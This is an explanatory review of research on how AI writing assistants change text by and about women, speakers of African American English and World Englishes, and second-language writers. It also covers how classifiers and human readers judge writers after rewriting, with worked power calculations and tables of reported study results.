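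In OpenAI's later study, which also included recommendation letters, GPT-4o-mini's letters for users with female names had a more personal tone in 52.7 percent of pairs. That suggests a small effect, but the name belonged to the user requesting the letter, who was not necessarily its subject. The final stages of training, including reinforcement learning, made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the study, so results from ChatGPT in 2023 are a poor guide to how often current models produce them.

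### A test for rewriting

To test whether a model polishes emails differently for women and men, a researcher first needs real drafts that could have come from either. The researcher must edit or exclude any draft that hints at the writer's gender, such as one that mentions a husband.

Existing methods for such edits have different strengths. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) asked a model to swap genders in personal stories with as few changes as possible. When the narrator's gender changed, the partner's did too, so straight couples stayed straight. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) removed gender altogether, even from names inside email addresses, and accepted edits between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original length. That range is too wide for measuring word use, because making a text 30 percent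 longer can lower a word category's share of the text by almost a quarter.

Next, the researcher prepares four versions of each request. One adds "The writer is a woman", another adds "The writer is a man", a third adds nothing, and the fourth adds "The writer lives in Canada" to show whether any personal detail changes the rewrite. The rest of the request must stay identical. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of prompts that broke this rule by calling 60-year-old military recruits "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. A test of signatures would need many names for each gender, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class.

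The model then rewrites every version several times, using a new conversation with memory turned off for each rewrite. For each draft, the researcher averages the share of words in each category under each label and subtracts the man's average from the woman's. A paired test shows whether the mean difference is distinguishable from zero.

The number of drafts depends on how much the differences vary from one draft to another:

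> variance of the differences = 2 × (run-to-run SD)² / rewrites per label + (SD of the label's effect across drafts)²

> drafts needed = (z + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (effect to detect)²

Here SD is the standard deviation, and z is 1.96 for a single test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Suppose the emotion share of a 200-word email has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between runs, and the label's effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between drafts. A researcher wants to detect an average effect of 0.2 points, or two extra emotion words in every five emails. With five rewrites per label, the variance is 2 × 1.0² / 5 + 0.3² = 0.49, and a single test needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.04, or about 100 drafts. Testing 12 categories with a Bonferroni correction raises the critical z to 2.87 and the number of drafts to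 about 170.

| Rewrites per label | Drafts for one category | Drafts for 12 categories | Total rewrites for 12 categories, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 720 | 2,880 |
| 5 | 100 | 170 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 40 | 70 | 5,600 |

Rewriting each draft several times under each label reduces the number of drafts needed, but not the number of model runs. Good drafts are usually harder to obtain than model runs, so five rewrites per label is a reasonable compromise. Detecting an effect half as large, 0.1 points, would require four times as many drafts. These figures are based on invented standard deviations, so a researcher should estimate the real ones from a small pilot.

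The researcher should choose the categories in advance. If she wants to look for unexpected words instead, she could find them in half the drafts and test them in the other half, which avoids the inflated estimates in *Marked Pedagogies*. This search needs more text. In *Marked Pedagogies*, about 90 percent of the top 20 words were statistically significant with 300 essays per label, and all were with 600.

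The same design works for race, age and disability, but each needs its own labels, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. Age is the largest gap in the evidence, since none of the studies of feedback, names or reference letters reported results by the writer's or subject's age.

### When adapting to the writer is wanted

People sometimes want a model to take account of who they are, so a difference between labels isn't always a fault. *PersonaMail* (2026), which describes an email tool that learns its user's preferences, lists age, culture and gender dynamics among the things that shape tone between writer and recipient. Someone might reasonably want a more deferential email to an elderly relative than to a friend. Writers may also differ in how much of themselves they want to show. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), researchers asked participants which parts of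 their identity, including gender and race, came across in their writing and which didn't.

When a user asks a model to make a text sound like her, her gender predicts very little about the style she wants. If women and men differ by a d of 0.20 on some word category, gender accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between writers. A few of her old emails would be a much better guide. A model that adds warmth because she is a woman is applying a stereotype, even if the result suits her.

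It also matters whether the writer invited the change. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that "keep in mind, I am Black" signals that the user may want race to affect the answer, while mentioning a volunteer job doesn't. By the same reasoning, an email signature gives a model no reason to change the tone. A model can still stereotype a user who invites the change. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods that were home to only 7.8 percent of the cities' Black residents.

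Disability shows why the purpose of the text matters. A writer who mentions dyslexia may want thorough spelling corrections and explanations in short sentences, but that is no reason to simplify the vocabulary of a cover letter that an employer will read. In *Marked Pedagogies*, students with a learning disability received comments with a similar mistake, which urged them to write shorter, simpler sentences and offered less advice about their arguments. *Marked Pedagogies* still suggests that some tailoring may be better than ignoring students' needs, as long as developers are open about what the model does.

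Leaving identity out doesn't guarantee neutral treatment either. When no race was stated, the recommendations that Kantharuban and colleagues collected were closest to those for White users. Users can't rely on asking the models whether race played a role, because the models' answers tended to obscure its influence when the researchers asked.

A more reliable test is to compare rewrites made with and without a label naming the writer's group. A researcher could collect several emails that a person wrote unaided, then have a model polish a new draft by that person under both conditions. The model has adapted to the writer if the label brings the rewrite closer to the person's own emails, but it has applied a stereotype if the label only brings the rewrite closer to the group's average.

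## African American English, World Englishes and second-language writers

Compression should most affect writers whose ordinary English is furthest from the style that models produce. That style is close to standard American English and further from African American English and World Englishes, which are established national varieties such as Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. People who learned English as a second language may also write in ways that a model treats as errors.

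None of these kinds of writing corresponds exactly to a race or a nationality. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) describes African American English as a variety with its own grammatical patterns that many, but not all, African Americans use. Its speakers often switch to standard English at work. Most of the research measures how often models avoid or remove a variety's distinctive forms, which is narrower than measuring emotional, cognitive or social wording. No published study seems to have compared shifts in LIWC's categories between these writers and others.

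### Meanings that word lists miss

In African American English, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses this habitual "be" as one of five grammatical features to identify the variety. If a model changes the sentence to "he is walking to school", it describes something happening now instead of a habit. If the model writes "he always walks to school", it keeps the habitual meaning, but LIWC-22 counts "always" as an all-or-none word, so the writer appears more absolute than in the original. LIWC-22 also doesn't distinguish habitual "be" from other uses of "be".

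Multiple negation causes a similar problem. Rewriting "I ain't doing nothing wrong" as "I'm not doing anything wrong" cuts the negation count from two to one without changing the meaning.

Set phrases convey much of the social meaning in World Englishes. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) explain that "kindly" expresses respect for rank in Indian English, "my dear" expresses solidarity in Nigerian English, and the Singaporean particle "lah" adjusts how assertive a sentence sounds. A word list based on American usage may leave out "lah". It may include "kindly" and "respected", but probably as words for kindness or approval, which misses the deference in "Respected sir".

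Navneet and colleagues give the example "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly". "Please" is on LIWC's politeness list. If "kindly" isn't, the politeness share rises from zero to about 14 percent, or one word in seven. The email would then score as more polite, although the writer has lost her usual way of showing respect.

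### How models continue African American English

The largest test of how models handle African American English is *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a July audit of six downloadable models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took tweets of at least ten words from accounts that an earlier study had linked to African American users, mainly by location. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate each tweet into standard American English, then back into African American English to check that the meaning had survived. This produced 17,479 sets of three versions. Three native speakers of the dialect reviewed 2,000 of the sets, and all three agreed on whether the meaning matched in 91.3 percent of them.

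To measure preference, the researchers cut each tweet and its translation in two. They showed a model the first part in one variety and asked whether the African American English or the standard English ending continued it better. In the example they highlight, the tweet begins "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

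Across all the tweets, the preference was weaker and varied more. The table shows how often each model chose the standard ending.

| Model | After a standard beginning (%) | After an African American English beginning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9 | 69.6 |
| Phi-4 | 79.1 | 59.9 |
| Mistral | 71.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3 | 36.6 |

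Four models chose the standard ending more than half the time even after a beginning in the dialect, while Gemma 3 usually matched the dialect. DeepSeek's choices didn't depend on the beginning, but each of the other five models chose the standard ending less often after a beginning in the dialect.

These percentages depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. Their main method looked for a shift in meaning near the middle. When they cut at the exact midpoint or at a random point, the models matched the dialect more often. Phi-4, for example, chose the African American English ending 60.1 percent of the time rather than 40.1, and under at least one of the alternative cuts, all six models chose it more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to the cruder cuts leaving missing or repeated words where a beginning meets an ending from the other version, so that the models reject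 the mismatch for its grammar. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the multiple-choice results weak evidence of how strong the preference is.

The researchers put more weight on probability-based measures such as perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. All six models gave the standard endings lower perplexity than the dialect ones, whichever variety came first. A related score barely changed with the cutting method and showed the strongest preference for standard English with multiple negation.

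Probability is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it partly reflects how common a phrase is. "Imma" is rarer than "I'm going to" in training text, so its baseline probability is lower. An earlier "ain't" could make "Imma" ten times as likely and still leave it less likely than "I'm going to". The perplexity results show that these models favour standard English, but not that they fail to adjust to dialect in the preceding text.

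De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversation. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini write the next turn for 100 excerpts from interviews in which African American interviewers spoke with people they knew well. A classifier found at least one of the five dialect features in 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns, compared with 14 percent of the human turns. With only 100 human turns, the true human rate could be from about 8 to 22 percent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

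The models' failure to use the dialect doesn't seem to come from failing to recognize it. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini identified the five features better than the other models but used them least. A model that recognizes "she fun" as normal African American English may therefore still change it to "she is fun".

Neither experiment involved rewriting. A model that continues a text has to choose every word, while one that rewrites a draft can copy its words. Copying should help preserve dialect forms, but a request to "improve" a text or fix its grammar can prompt the model to remove them. The same tendency could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in rewriting, and only an experiment on drafts could show which.

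The audit's six models labeled the tweets and their translations positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets that kept their label after translation into standard English and back, the standard English version got a different label in 13 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model. Replacing LIWC with a language model therefore doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a model may score the emotion differently when a rewrite has only standardized the grammar and spelling.

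### What Black users want

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in seven situations, including customer service, online courses, and completing the user's own emails and text messages. Respondents could choose always standard English, always African American English, automatic matching, a switch they controlled, or no preference. Most answers favored either standard English or the switch. Respondents preferred standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

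The survey was about when a model should produce the dialect, which is a slightly different question from whether it should keep dialect the user has written. Someone who wants suggestions in standard English for a work email might still object if a model "corrected" a message to her sister.

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, came closer to studying editing. They interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. A substantial number valued the tools for improving their style and making them sound more professional. But the tools failed to recognize names and expressions common in Black communities, and participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating. The lead researcher recruited partly through personal social media and group chats, so we can't tell from these interviews how common such reactions are.

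Participants in the interviews were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to imitate African American English, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them. Poor imitation may not be the whole reason, since even a convincing imitation can be unwelcome if the user didn't ask for it. In a second part of the study by Sandoval and colleagues, 228 Black Americans rated text in the dialect without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. When the researchers asked for the dialect and supplied examples, the models' text generally seemed as authentic as transcribed speech. An exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which raters leaned slightly towards finding mocking.

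### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet and colleagues tested rewriting on 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles that they collected, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English. They also compiled a list of 108 markers of the three World Englishes. Five small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, rewrote every text under three prompts. One prompt asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, and another asked for better clarity and grammar. The third, which also asked the model to preserve regional expressions, reduced the losses somewhat.

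The study's main measure is the identity erasure rate:

> identity erasure rate = (markers in original − markers in rewrite) / markers in original

For example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. The measure counts forms, so "kindly" counts as lost even if the model replaces it with an equally respectful phrase, and as kept if it remains in a sentence that has otherwise become brusque.

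For the professional prompt, the study reports an average erasure rate of 11.6 percent (10.3 percent across all three prompts), but a table of individual markers shows that the models removed 53.1 percent of them overall. Quoting either figure alone could mislead readers, because the two appear to use different denominators.

The texts contain only 624 markers in total, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts have none. The erasure rate is undefined for a text without markers, and the researchers say they left such texts out. Yet their reported sample sizes include every text. If the average counted texts without markers as having lost nothing, the two results would fit together. Suppose 325 texts had markers, about two each, and lost 53 percent of them on average:

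> (0.53 × 325 + 0 × 1,165) / 1,490 = 0.116

This matches the reported average of 11.6 percent, but it is only a likely explanation because the researchers don't describe the calculation this way. If it is right, the lower figure mostly reflects how many texts contained no markers, and the higher figure is a better guide to what happens to markers that are present.

The table of individual markers also divides them by type. It covers all five models under the professional prompt.

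| Type of marker | Example of a change | Markers in the texts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" → "Discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" → "Take necessary action" | 260 | 37.1% |

This table counts only markers, so the contrast between politeness and vocabulary doesn't depend on how the average treats texts without markers. The contrast is the study's most relevant result for social wording, because it suggests that rewriting is especially likely to remove the phrases that express a writer's relationship to the reader. But a few phrases, such as "kindly", may make up much of the 198 politeness markers, in which case the 71.5 percent may largely describe how models treat those phrases.

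Of the models, Mistral removed the most markers, yet its rewrites had the highest embedding similarity to the originals. This is further evidence that a high similarity score doesn't mean a rewrite has kept the writer's tone. Qwen3 removed the fewest markers but had the lowest similarity, at 0.589. That is low for a rewrite, so some of its outputs may have contained something other than a rewrite, such as comments that repeated the original phrases.

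The American texts can't serve as a comparison group, because the list has no markers of American English for a model to remove. To find out whether a model changes Indian writers' emails more than American writers' emails, a researcher would need a measure that applies to both, such as the proportion of words replaced or a politeness score from readers who know each variety.

### Traces of a first language

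Academic English can reflect a writer's first language even without phrases like "do the needful". *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* tested whether such traces survive rewriting, using 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts from eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers inferred each group label from the authors' names and affiliations, so an author with a Chinese name who grew up speaking English could be mislabeled.

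Three models rewrote the abstracts under three prompts. The first prompt asked for proofreading, the second for a rewrite to the standard of a high-quality publication, and the third for corrections to grammar, spelling and phrasing. The researchers describe the prompts as increasingly strong, although the second seems to invite more change than the third. They report only the average across the three prompts, so readers can't tell whether proofreading alone removes the traces.

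Two classifiers then predicted each author's first language. The F1 score combines the share of a group's abstracts that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns an abstract to that group. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eight equal groups would give about 0.13.

| Publication date | F1, original abstracts | F1, rewritten abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.37–0.57 |
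| 2016–2022 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.35–0.46 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.34–0.41 |

The ranges cover different combinations of classifier and rewriting model. First languages also became harder to identify in the originals over time, mostly before ChatGPT and around the time machine translation improved. But rewriting lowered the scores more than that earlier decline did. The researchers regard the effect of rewriting as an upper bound on what happens in practice, since authors rarely have a model rewrite a whole abstract.

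Both classifiers were trained on original abstracts, so their lower scores on rewritten ones don't prove that the traces have gone. Their mistakes suggest that the new style partly confused them. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognized only 11 percent of the British ones, down from 56 percent. Its precision and recall imply that the number of abstracts it labeled American roughly doubled, which fits the idea that models pull writing towards American English. But the number it labeled Korean also nearly doubled, and there is no obvious reason why GPT-4o would make English prose more like that of Korean writers.

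### Indian and American writers using suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, avoided that kind of confusion by training one classifier on text written with AI suggestions and another on text written without them. They studied suggestions rather than rewriting. Sixty people in India and 58 in the United States wrote about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

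A classifier could tell Indian from American writing 90.6 percent of the time when the writers had no suggestions, and 83.5 percent of the time when they did. Accuracy fell more for the emails, from 82.9 to 60 percent, because they didn't mention national dishes or festivals that could identify the writer's country. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails in the group with suggestions, so a classifier that always guessed "Indian" would have scored 55 percent. Those emails therefore contained little that the classifier could use to tell the two groups apart, although 65 emails are few for training one.

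Suggestions appeared to change Indians' writing more than Americans'. Indians with suggestions wrote more like unaided Americans (d = 0.22), while Americans with suggestions wrote only slightly more like unaided Indians (d = 0.12). The difference between these two effects is less certain than it seems, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same people appear in many pairs. Indians also accepted more suggested text, which made up 53 percent of their essays and 42 percent of the Americans'. This could explain part of the difference even if the model treated both groups alike.

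Vocabulary converged as well. Without suggestions, the Indian essays repeated words more (d = 0.41), and with suggestions the difference nearly disappeared (d = 0.04). Agarwal and colleagues tested each gap separately but did not test the change between them. A rough calculation from their figures gives z ≈ 2.0 for the change, which is barely significant, and accounting for each person having written four essays could weaken it further.

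Correcting mistakes doesn't fully account for the convergence. A grammar checker found a similar drop in errors for both nationalities, but Indians' errors should have dropped more if corrections were the main cause. Some of the changes were in content. Indians writing without suggestions about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an essay written with suggestions contained the phrase "happiness and warmth".

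Suggestions can influence what people decide to say, because they appear before the writer has finished the thought. In the experiment, the first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas. A rewrite starts from a finished draft, so it has less influence over the subject, but it can change every sentence, including those where the writer would have ignored a suggestion. The experiment makes it more plausible that rewriting would make Indian and American emails more alike, but it doesn't show by how much.

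### Should models standardize people's English?

The main argument for standardizing is that some readers penalize dialect and second-language errors. Sandoval and colleagues note that discrimination at work and at school has given Black Americans good reason to avoid African American English outside personal settings. A model can remove the forms that would trigger an employer's prejudice against a job applicant, and a second-language writer may even pass for a native speaker. This help used to require an editor or a well-placed friend. It also saves time: in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants finished a task in about 180 seconds with suggestions and 278 without.

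The usual reply is that the writer should decide whether to standardize. If a model standardizes her text without being asked, she does not get to decide, and she may not notice the change. The standard version may also lose meaning carried by forms such as "kindly" or habitual "be". Standardizing also leaves prejudice against dialects in place, and if most people's writing becomes standard, those who keep their dialect may stand out even more.

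Both sides would give standard English to a writer who asks for it, but they disagree about vague requests such as "improve this". De Timmerman and colleagues argue that speakers of a dialect shouldn't have to ask for accommodation, because asking burdens people whom these systems already disadvantage. They are discussing chatbots' replies, where accommodating a user means producing the dialect, which risks the unwelcome imitation that Basoah and colleagues describe. When rewriting, a model only has to keep the dialect forms the writer used.

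That default would not suit everyone. "Discuss about" is on Navneet and colleagues' list of Indian English markers, but a German student who writes it has probably made a mistake and would want to know. The phrase alone doesn't show whether a model should correct it. Guessing the writer's background from other clues would bring back the risk of stereotyping. Asking her takes a few seconds, which may be a nuisance for a short email, but the choice seems important enough to justify the question for a job application or a letter to a landlord.

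## What readers and classifiers infer about the writer after rewriting

A phrase such as "do the needful" hints at where a writer comes from, and the rest of her wording gives fainter clues to her gender, age and education. Rewriting changes these clues, so it may change what others infer about her. In tests, trait classifiers identified most traits less accurately after rewriting, and human readers judged the writer more favorably.

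### How classifiers did on rewritten texts

Sourati and colleagues compared how well their trait classifiers did on original texts and on rewrites of them. They predicted gender, age and party from the congressional speeches, personality from 2,348 student essays, empathy from essays that 57 people wrote about news articles, and moral values from Facebook posts. Questionnaires showed whether each writer scored high or low on personality, empathy and moral values. Some classifiers used word frequencies, and others used embeddings.

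The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (how often a label is right) and recall (how much of a group the classifier finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then averaged the groups' F1 scores, which lowers the score of a classifier that favors one group. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, for example, a classifier that labels 60 percent of each group correctly scores 0.60. One that labels 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women correctly has the same overall accuracy but scores 0.58.

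| Trait | F1, originals | F1, rewrites | F1 by chance | Lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |

The paper sums up these losses as an average decline of 6 percent, meaning about 0.06 on the F1 scale. This decline is large relative to the classifiers' original lead over chance, which was small. For gender, that lead fell by about a third, from 0.199 to 0.128, and for age it almost disappeared.

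Some of the loss may be a statistical artifact. The researchers kept only classifiers that beat chance on the originals, and any that passed partly by luck would tend to do worse on other texts. This matters most for age, where the margin over chance on the originals was smallest.

The significance tests also overstate how certain the results are because they count every training run as a separate observation, and extra runs can't show whether a result would hold for other people. The gender comparison has 1,372 runs but only 710 speakers, and the empathy comparison has 6,557 runs but only 57 authors.

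One trait, care (the moral concern about harm to others), became easier to predict after rewriting, with F1 rising from 0.619 to 0.648. Sourati and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may lead them to preserve or strengthen wording that expresses care.

### Why the classifiers' mistakes leaned one way

In their new mistakes after rewriting, the classifiers labeled women's speeches as men's more often than the reverse, and they leaned towards older age groups and Democrats. These mistakes should have gone in both directions about equally if rewriting had only blurred the differences between groups. The classifiers also predicted lower empathy on three of the questionnaire's four scales, all except personal distress.

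After rewriting, the classifiers' predictions switched in one direction most consistently for party (d = 1.35) and age (d = 1.09), and less consistently for gender (d = 0.37) and empathy (d = 0.35). These values compare how many predictions switched in each direction across training runs, so they don't measure how far rewriting moved the prediction for a typical text.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewritten texts often align with the style of older, male, politically liberal people. Word counts from the same speeches suggest a less dramatic explanation. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, the share of social words in women's speeches fell below the share in men's originals. A classifier that had learned to associate fewer social words with men would label most of the rewrites as men's, even though women's rewrites still contained more of these words than men's.

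The same reasoning applies to political party. Republicans originally used more certitude words and adverbs than Democrats, but rephrasing cut both so sharply that the Republicans' rewrites had lower rates than the Democrats' originals. A classifier relying on either cue would therefore be more likely to label the rewritten text "Democrat".

The real classifiers combined far more cues than these, and some cues suggest the opposite gender. For instance, rewriting also removed cognitive words, which should make a speech look more like a woman's.

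A classifier can also perform worse even when rewriting preserves a cue to the writer's traits. Rewriting left the link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words intact, yet the F1 score for predicting neuroticism fell from 0.618 to 0.556, where chance is about 0.50. Classifiers that used embeddings, which depend less on exact word choice, lost less of their performance than those that used word frequencies.

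These results don't show that a person would mistake a woman's rewritten speech for a man's. Unlike a classifier, a human reader hasn't learned the average rate of adverbs in the Congressional Record. The paper says rewriting shifts "the perceptions about the authors", but nobody in this part of the research read the speeches and judged the speakers.

### What human readers concluded

In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the writers. The writers were 1,501 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. In the summer of 2025, each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another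 paragraph from one of these three inputs, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view.

Writers edited the model's paragraph 23 percent of the time, usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 scales covering the text and its writer. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. The main comparison leaves out the 16 percent of cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not use the model's version in real life.

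The table lists some of the average changes on scales from 0 to 100, combining all three kinds of input.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative text | +22.7 |
| Optimistic writer | +9.5 |
| Clear text | +9.0 |
| Hope | +8.9 |
| Confident writer | +7.4 |
| Friendly writer | +4.5 |
| Extreme political opinion | +4.3 |
| Disgust | −3.1 |
| Anger | −3.2 |

The models made the writers seem friendlier while keeping or strengthening their opinions, as the rise in both confidence and extremity shows.

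The increase in confidence doesn't necessarily contradict the result from the congressional speeches, where rephrasing removed more than half of the certitude words. LIWC's certitude list includes "really" and "actually", and a sentence can sound surer without them. For example, "This policy is unfair" is arguably more assured than "This policy is really unfair". The two results also came from different texts and models, so they don't have to match.

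Readers also drew different conclusions about the writers' backgrounds. The odds ratios in the next table compare readers' judgments with and without AI assistance for the writer. For education and income, the ratio compares the odds that a reader places the writer above any given level. For the other two rows, it compares the odds that a reader picks that answer. The last column shows how the ratio would change a probability that started at 50%.

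| Judgment about the writer | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| More educated | 5.3 | 84% |
| Higher income | 4.4 | 81% |
| Native English speaker | 4.1 | 80% |
| White | 1.1 | 52% |

The change is smaller in percentage points when most readers already agree. If a reader had an 80 percent chance of judging a writer to be a native speaker, an odds ratio of 4.1 would raise it to 94 percent. The effect on readers' ideas about race is statistically significant but tiny, far smaller than the effects on their ideas about education, income and first language.

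The three models had almost identical effects. Across the 20 scales, each running from 0 to 100, the average absolute change was 8.4 points for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all three, but such close agreement between models from different companies makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one model.

Readers may make mistakes similar to the classifiers'. People have learned from years of human writing that polished prose tends to come from educated writers, and they apply that pattern to text where it no longer holds. If so, the effect could fade as readers learn how easy it has become to produce polished prose. Writers who produce it unaided would then lose some of the credit they now get for it.

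Learning that a writer used AI may reverse some of these gains. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people for their impressions of writers, then revealed how much AI had contributed. Disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially in social and interpersonal writing. A tenant who polishes an email with AI might therefore seem friendlier to her landlord unless he recognizes the style, in which case she might seem colder. The experiment measured the effect of disclosure, so it doesn't show whether AI-assisted text with disclosure leaves a writer worse off than her own draft would.

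### Rewriting a paragraph compared with writing from notes

Only some of the paragraphs in the experiment were rewrites. When a model received just a number, such as 80 out of 100 for a proposal, it had to invent the reasons and all the wording. When it received bullet points, it had the writer's reasons but little of her style. Röttger and colleagues found that the changes were smaller when the model started from a complete paragraph.

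| What the model received | Request | Average change on the 20 scales |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | Write a paragraph | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | Write a paragraph | 9.8 |
| Full paragraph | "Improve" it | 5.9 |
| Full paragraph | "Rewrite" it | 4.5 |

Rewriting therefore had roughly half the effect of writing from a rating or notes. If every impression shrank in proportion, the 7.4-point rise in confidence would be about 4 to 5 points for rewrites, and the 9.5-point rise in optimism about 5 to 7. These estimates are rough because some impressions surely depend on the input more than others. For example, a model can make a thin opinion much more informative when it has to supply its own arguments, but it has less room to do so when told to keep a paragraph's length. The odds ratios for education, income and first language also combine all the inputs, so they are probably too high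 for rewriting.

Bullet points helped surprisingly little. Given the writer's reasons, the model still produced a paragraph nearly as far from her own as when it had only a number. Readers seem to judge a writer mostly by how she expresses her reasons. If she wants readers to recognize her, a rough full draft is much more useful to a model than a neat outline.

Asking the model to improve a text changed readers' impressions more than asking it to rewrite one. In van Nuenen's stories, by contrast, the choice between "improve" and "rewrite" made almost no difference to the style markers. People asked to judge a political argument may notice improvements, such as a clearer main point, that a count of contractions and commas would miss.

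### Whose image changes most

Rewriting also made the writers seem more alike. The spread of readers' judgments shrank significantly on 22 of the 29 scales. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. With AI assistance, perceived confidence rose by 18.3 points at the 10th percentile but only 2.6 at the 90th.

The contrast between 18.3 and 2.6 is not a direct measure of compression, for two reasons. Writers near the top of a 100-point scale have little room to rise. Also, about ten readers rated each paragraph, so if the same ratings determine where a writer starts, some writers at the 10th percentile were rated low by chance and would have scored higher with other readers. Neither reason fully accounts for the result. The overall spread shrank, whereas luck alone would have left it as wide as before.

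These figures also pool the three kinds of input, and a model that receives only a rating has no information about how hesitantly the writer would have made her case. Compression is probably weaker when the model rewrites a full draft, because it can copy some of the hesitation from the draft.

These results pool all the writers, so they don't show whether AI assistance changes women's image more than men's, or older people's more than younger people's. The compression equation allows a limited prediction, because its slope can't exceed the ratio of the two spreads, which for confidence is 20.5 / 24.1, or 0.85. Suppose women's own paragraphs seemed 4 points less confident than men's. Compression alone would then shrink the gap to at most 3.4 points, so women would gain at least 0.6 points more than men.

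That change would be unequal but not obviously unfair, since it would bring the less confident-sounding group closer to the other. A model could also treat the groups differently, which would not show up in these pooled figures.

### Less empathy or more friendliness?

Classifiers predicted lower empathy after rewriting, while readers found the writers friendlier. Both could be right, because a salesman's email, for example, can be friendly without showing much feeling for its recipient. In the data from Sourati and colleagues, writers reported on a questionnaire whether they tend to feel concern for others or see things from other people's point of view, whereas in the UK experiment strangers judged how friendly the writers seemed.

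The classifiers' results also weaken the apparent conflict. After rewriting, they more often predicted that writers were agreeable, the personality trait closest to friendliness (d = 0.27). They also leaned strongly towards predicting that writers cared about harm to others (d = 1.54). Classifiers and readers therefore roughly agree on the traits most like the one the readers rated. The disagreement is mainly between the classifiers for empathy and those for similar traits.

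The empathy classifiers deserve less weight. They were trained on only 57 authors, so their predictions could easily depend on a few people's habits rather than on empathy. Rewriting also made pronouns much less frequent in those authors' essays and nearly eliminated conversational words such as "yeah" and "oh", while raising the share of affect words. If the more empathic authors happened to write more conversationally, a classifier would rate their essays as less empathic after those words were removed. A human reader would be more likely to notice the added affect words.

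The texts could also explain some of the difference. The empathy essays responded to news stories. Such responses are often personal, and making them less conversational could remove warmth. Political arguments contain more anger for the model to remove, and a writer who sounds less angry will usually seem friendlier even if the model adds no warmth. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask readers to rate both the empathy and the friendliness of the same rewritten essays.

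For now, the reader results are better evidence of how a landlord or an employer would see a writer, because people made those judgments. The classifier results are more useful for predicting what would happen if a company ran rewritten messages through a program trained on older, unaided writing.

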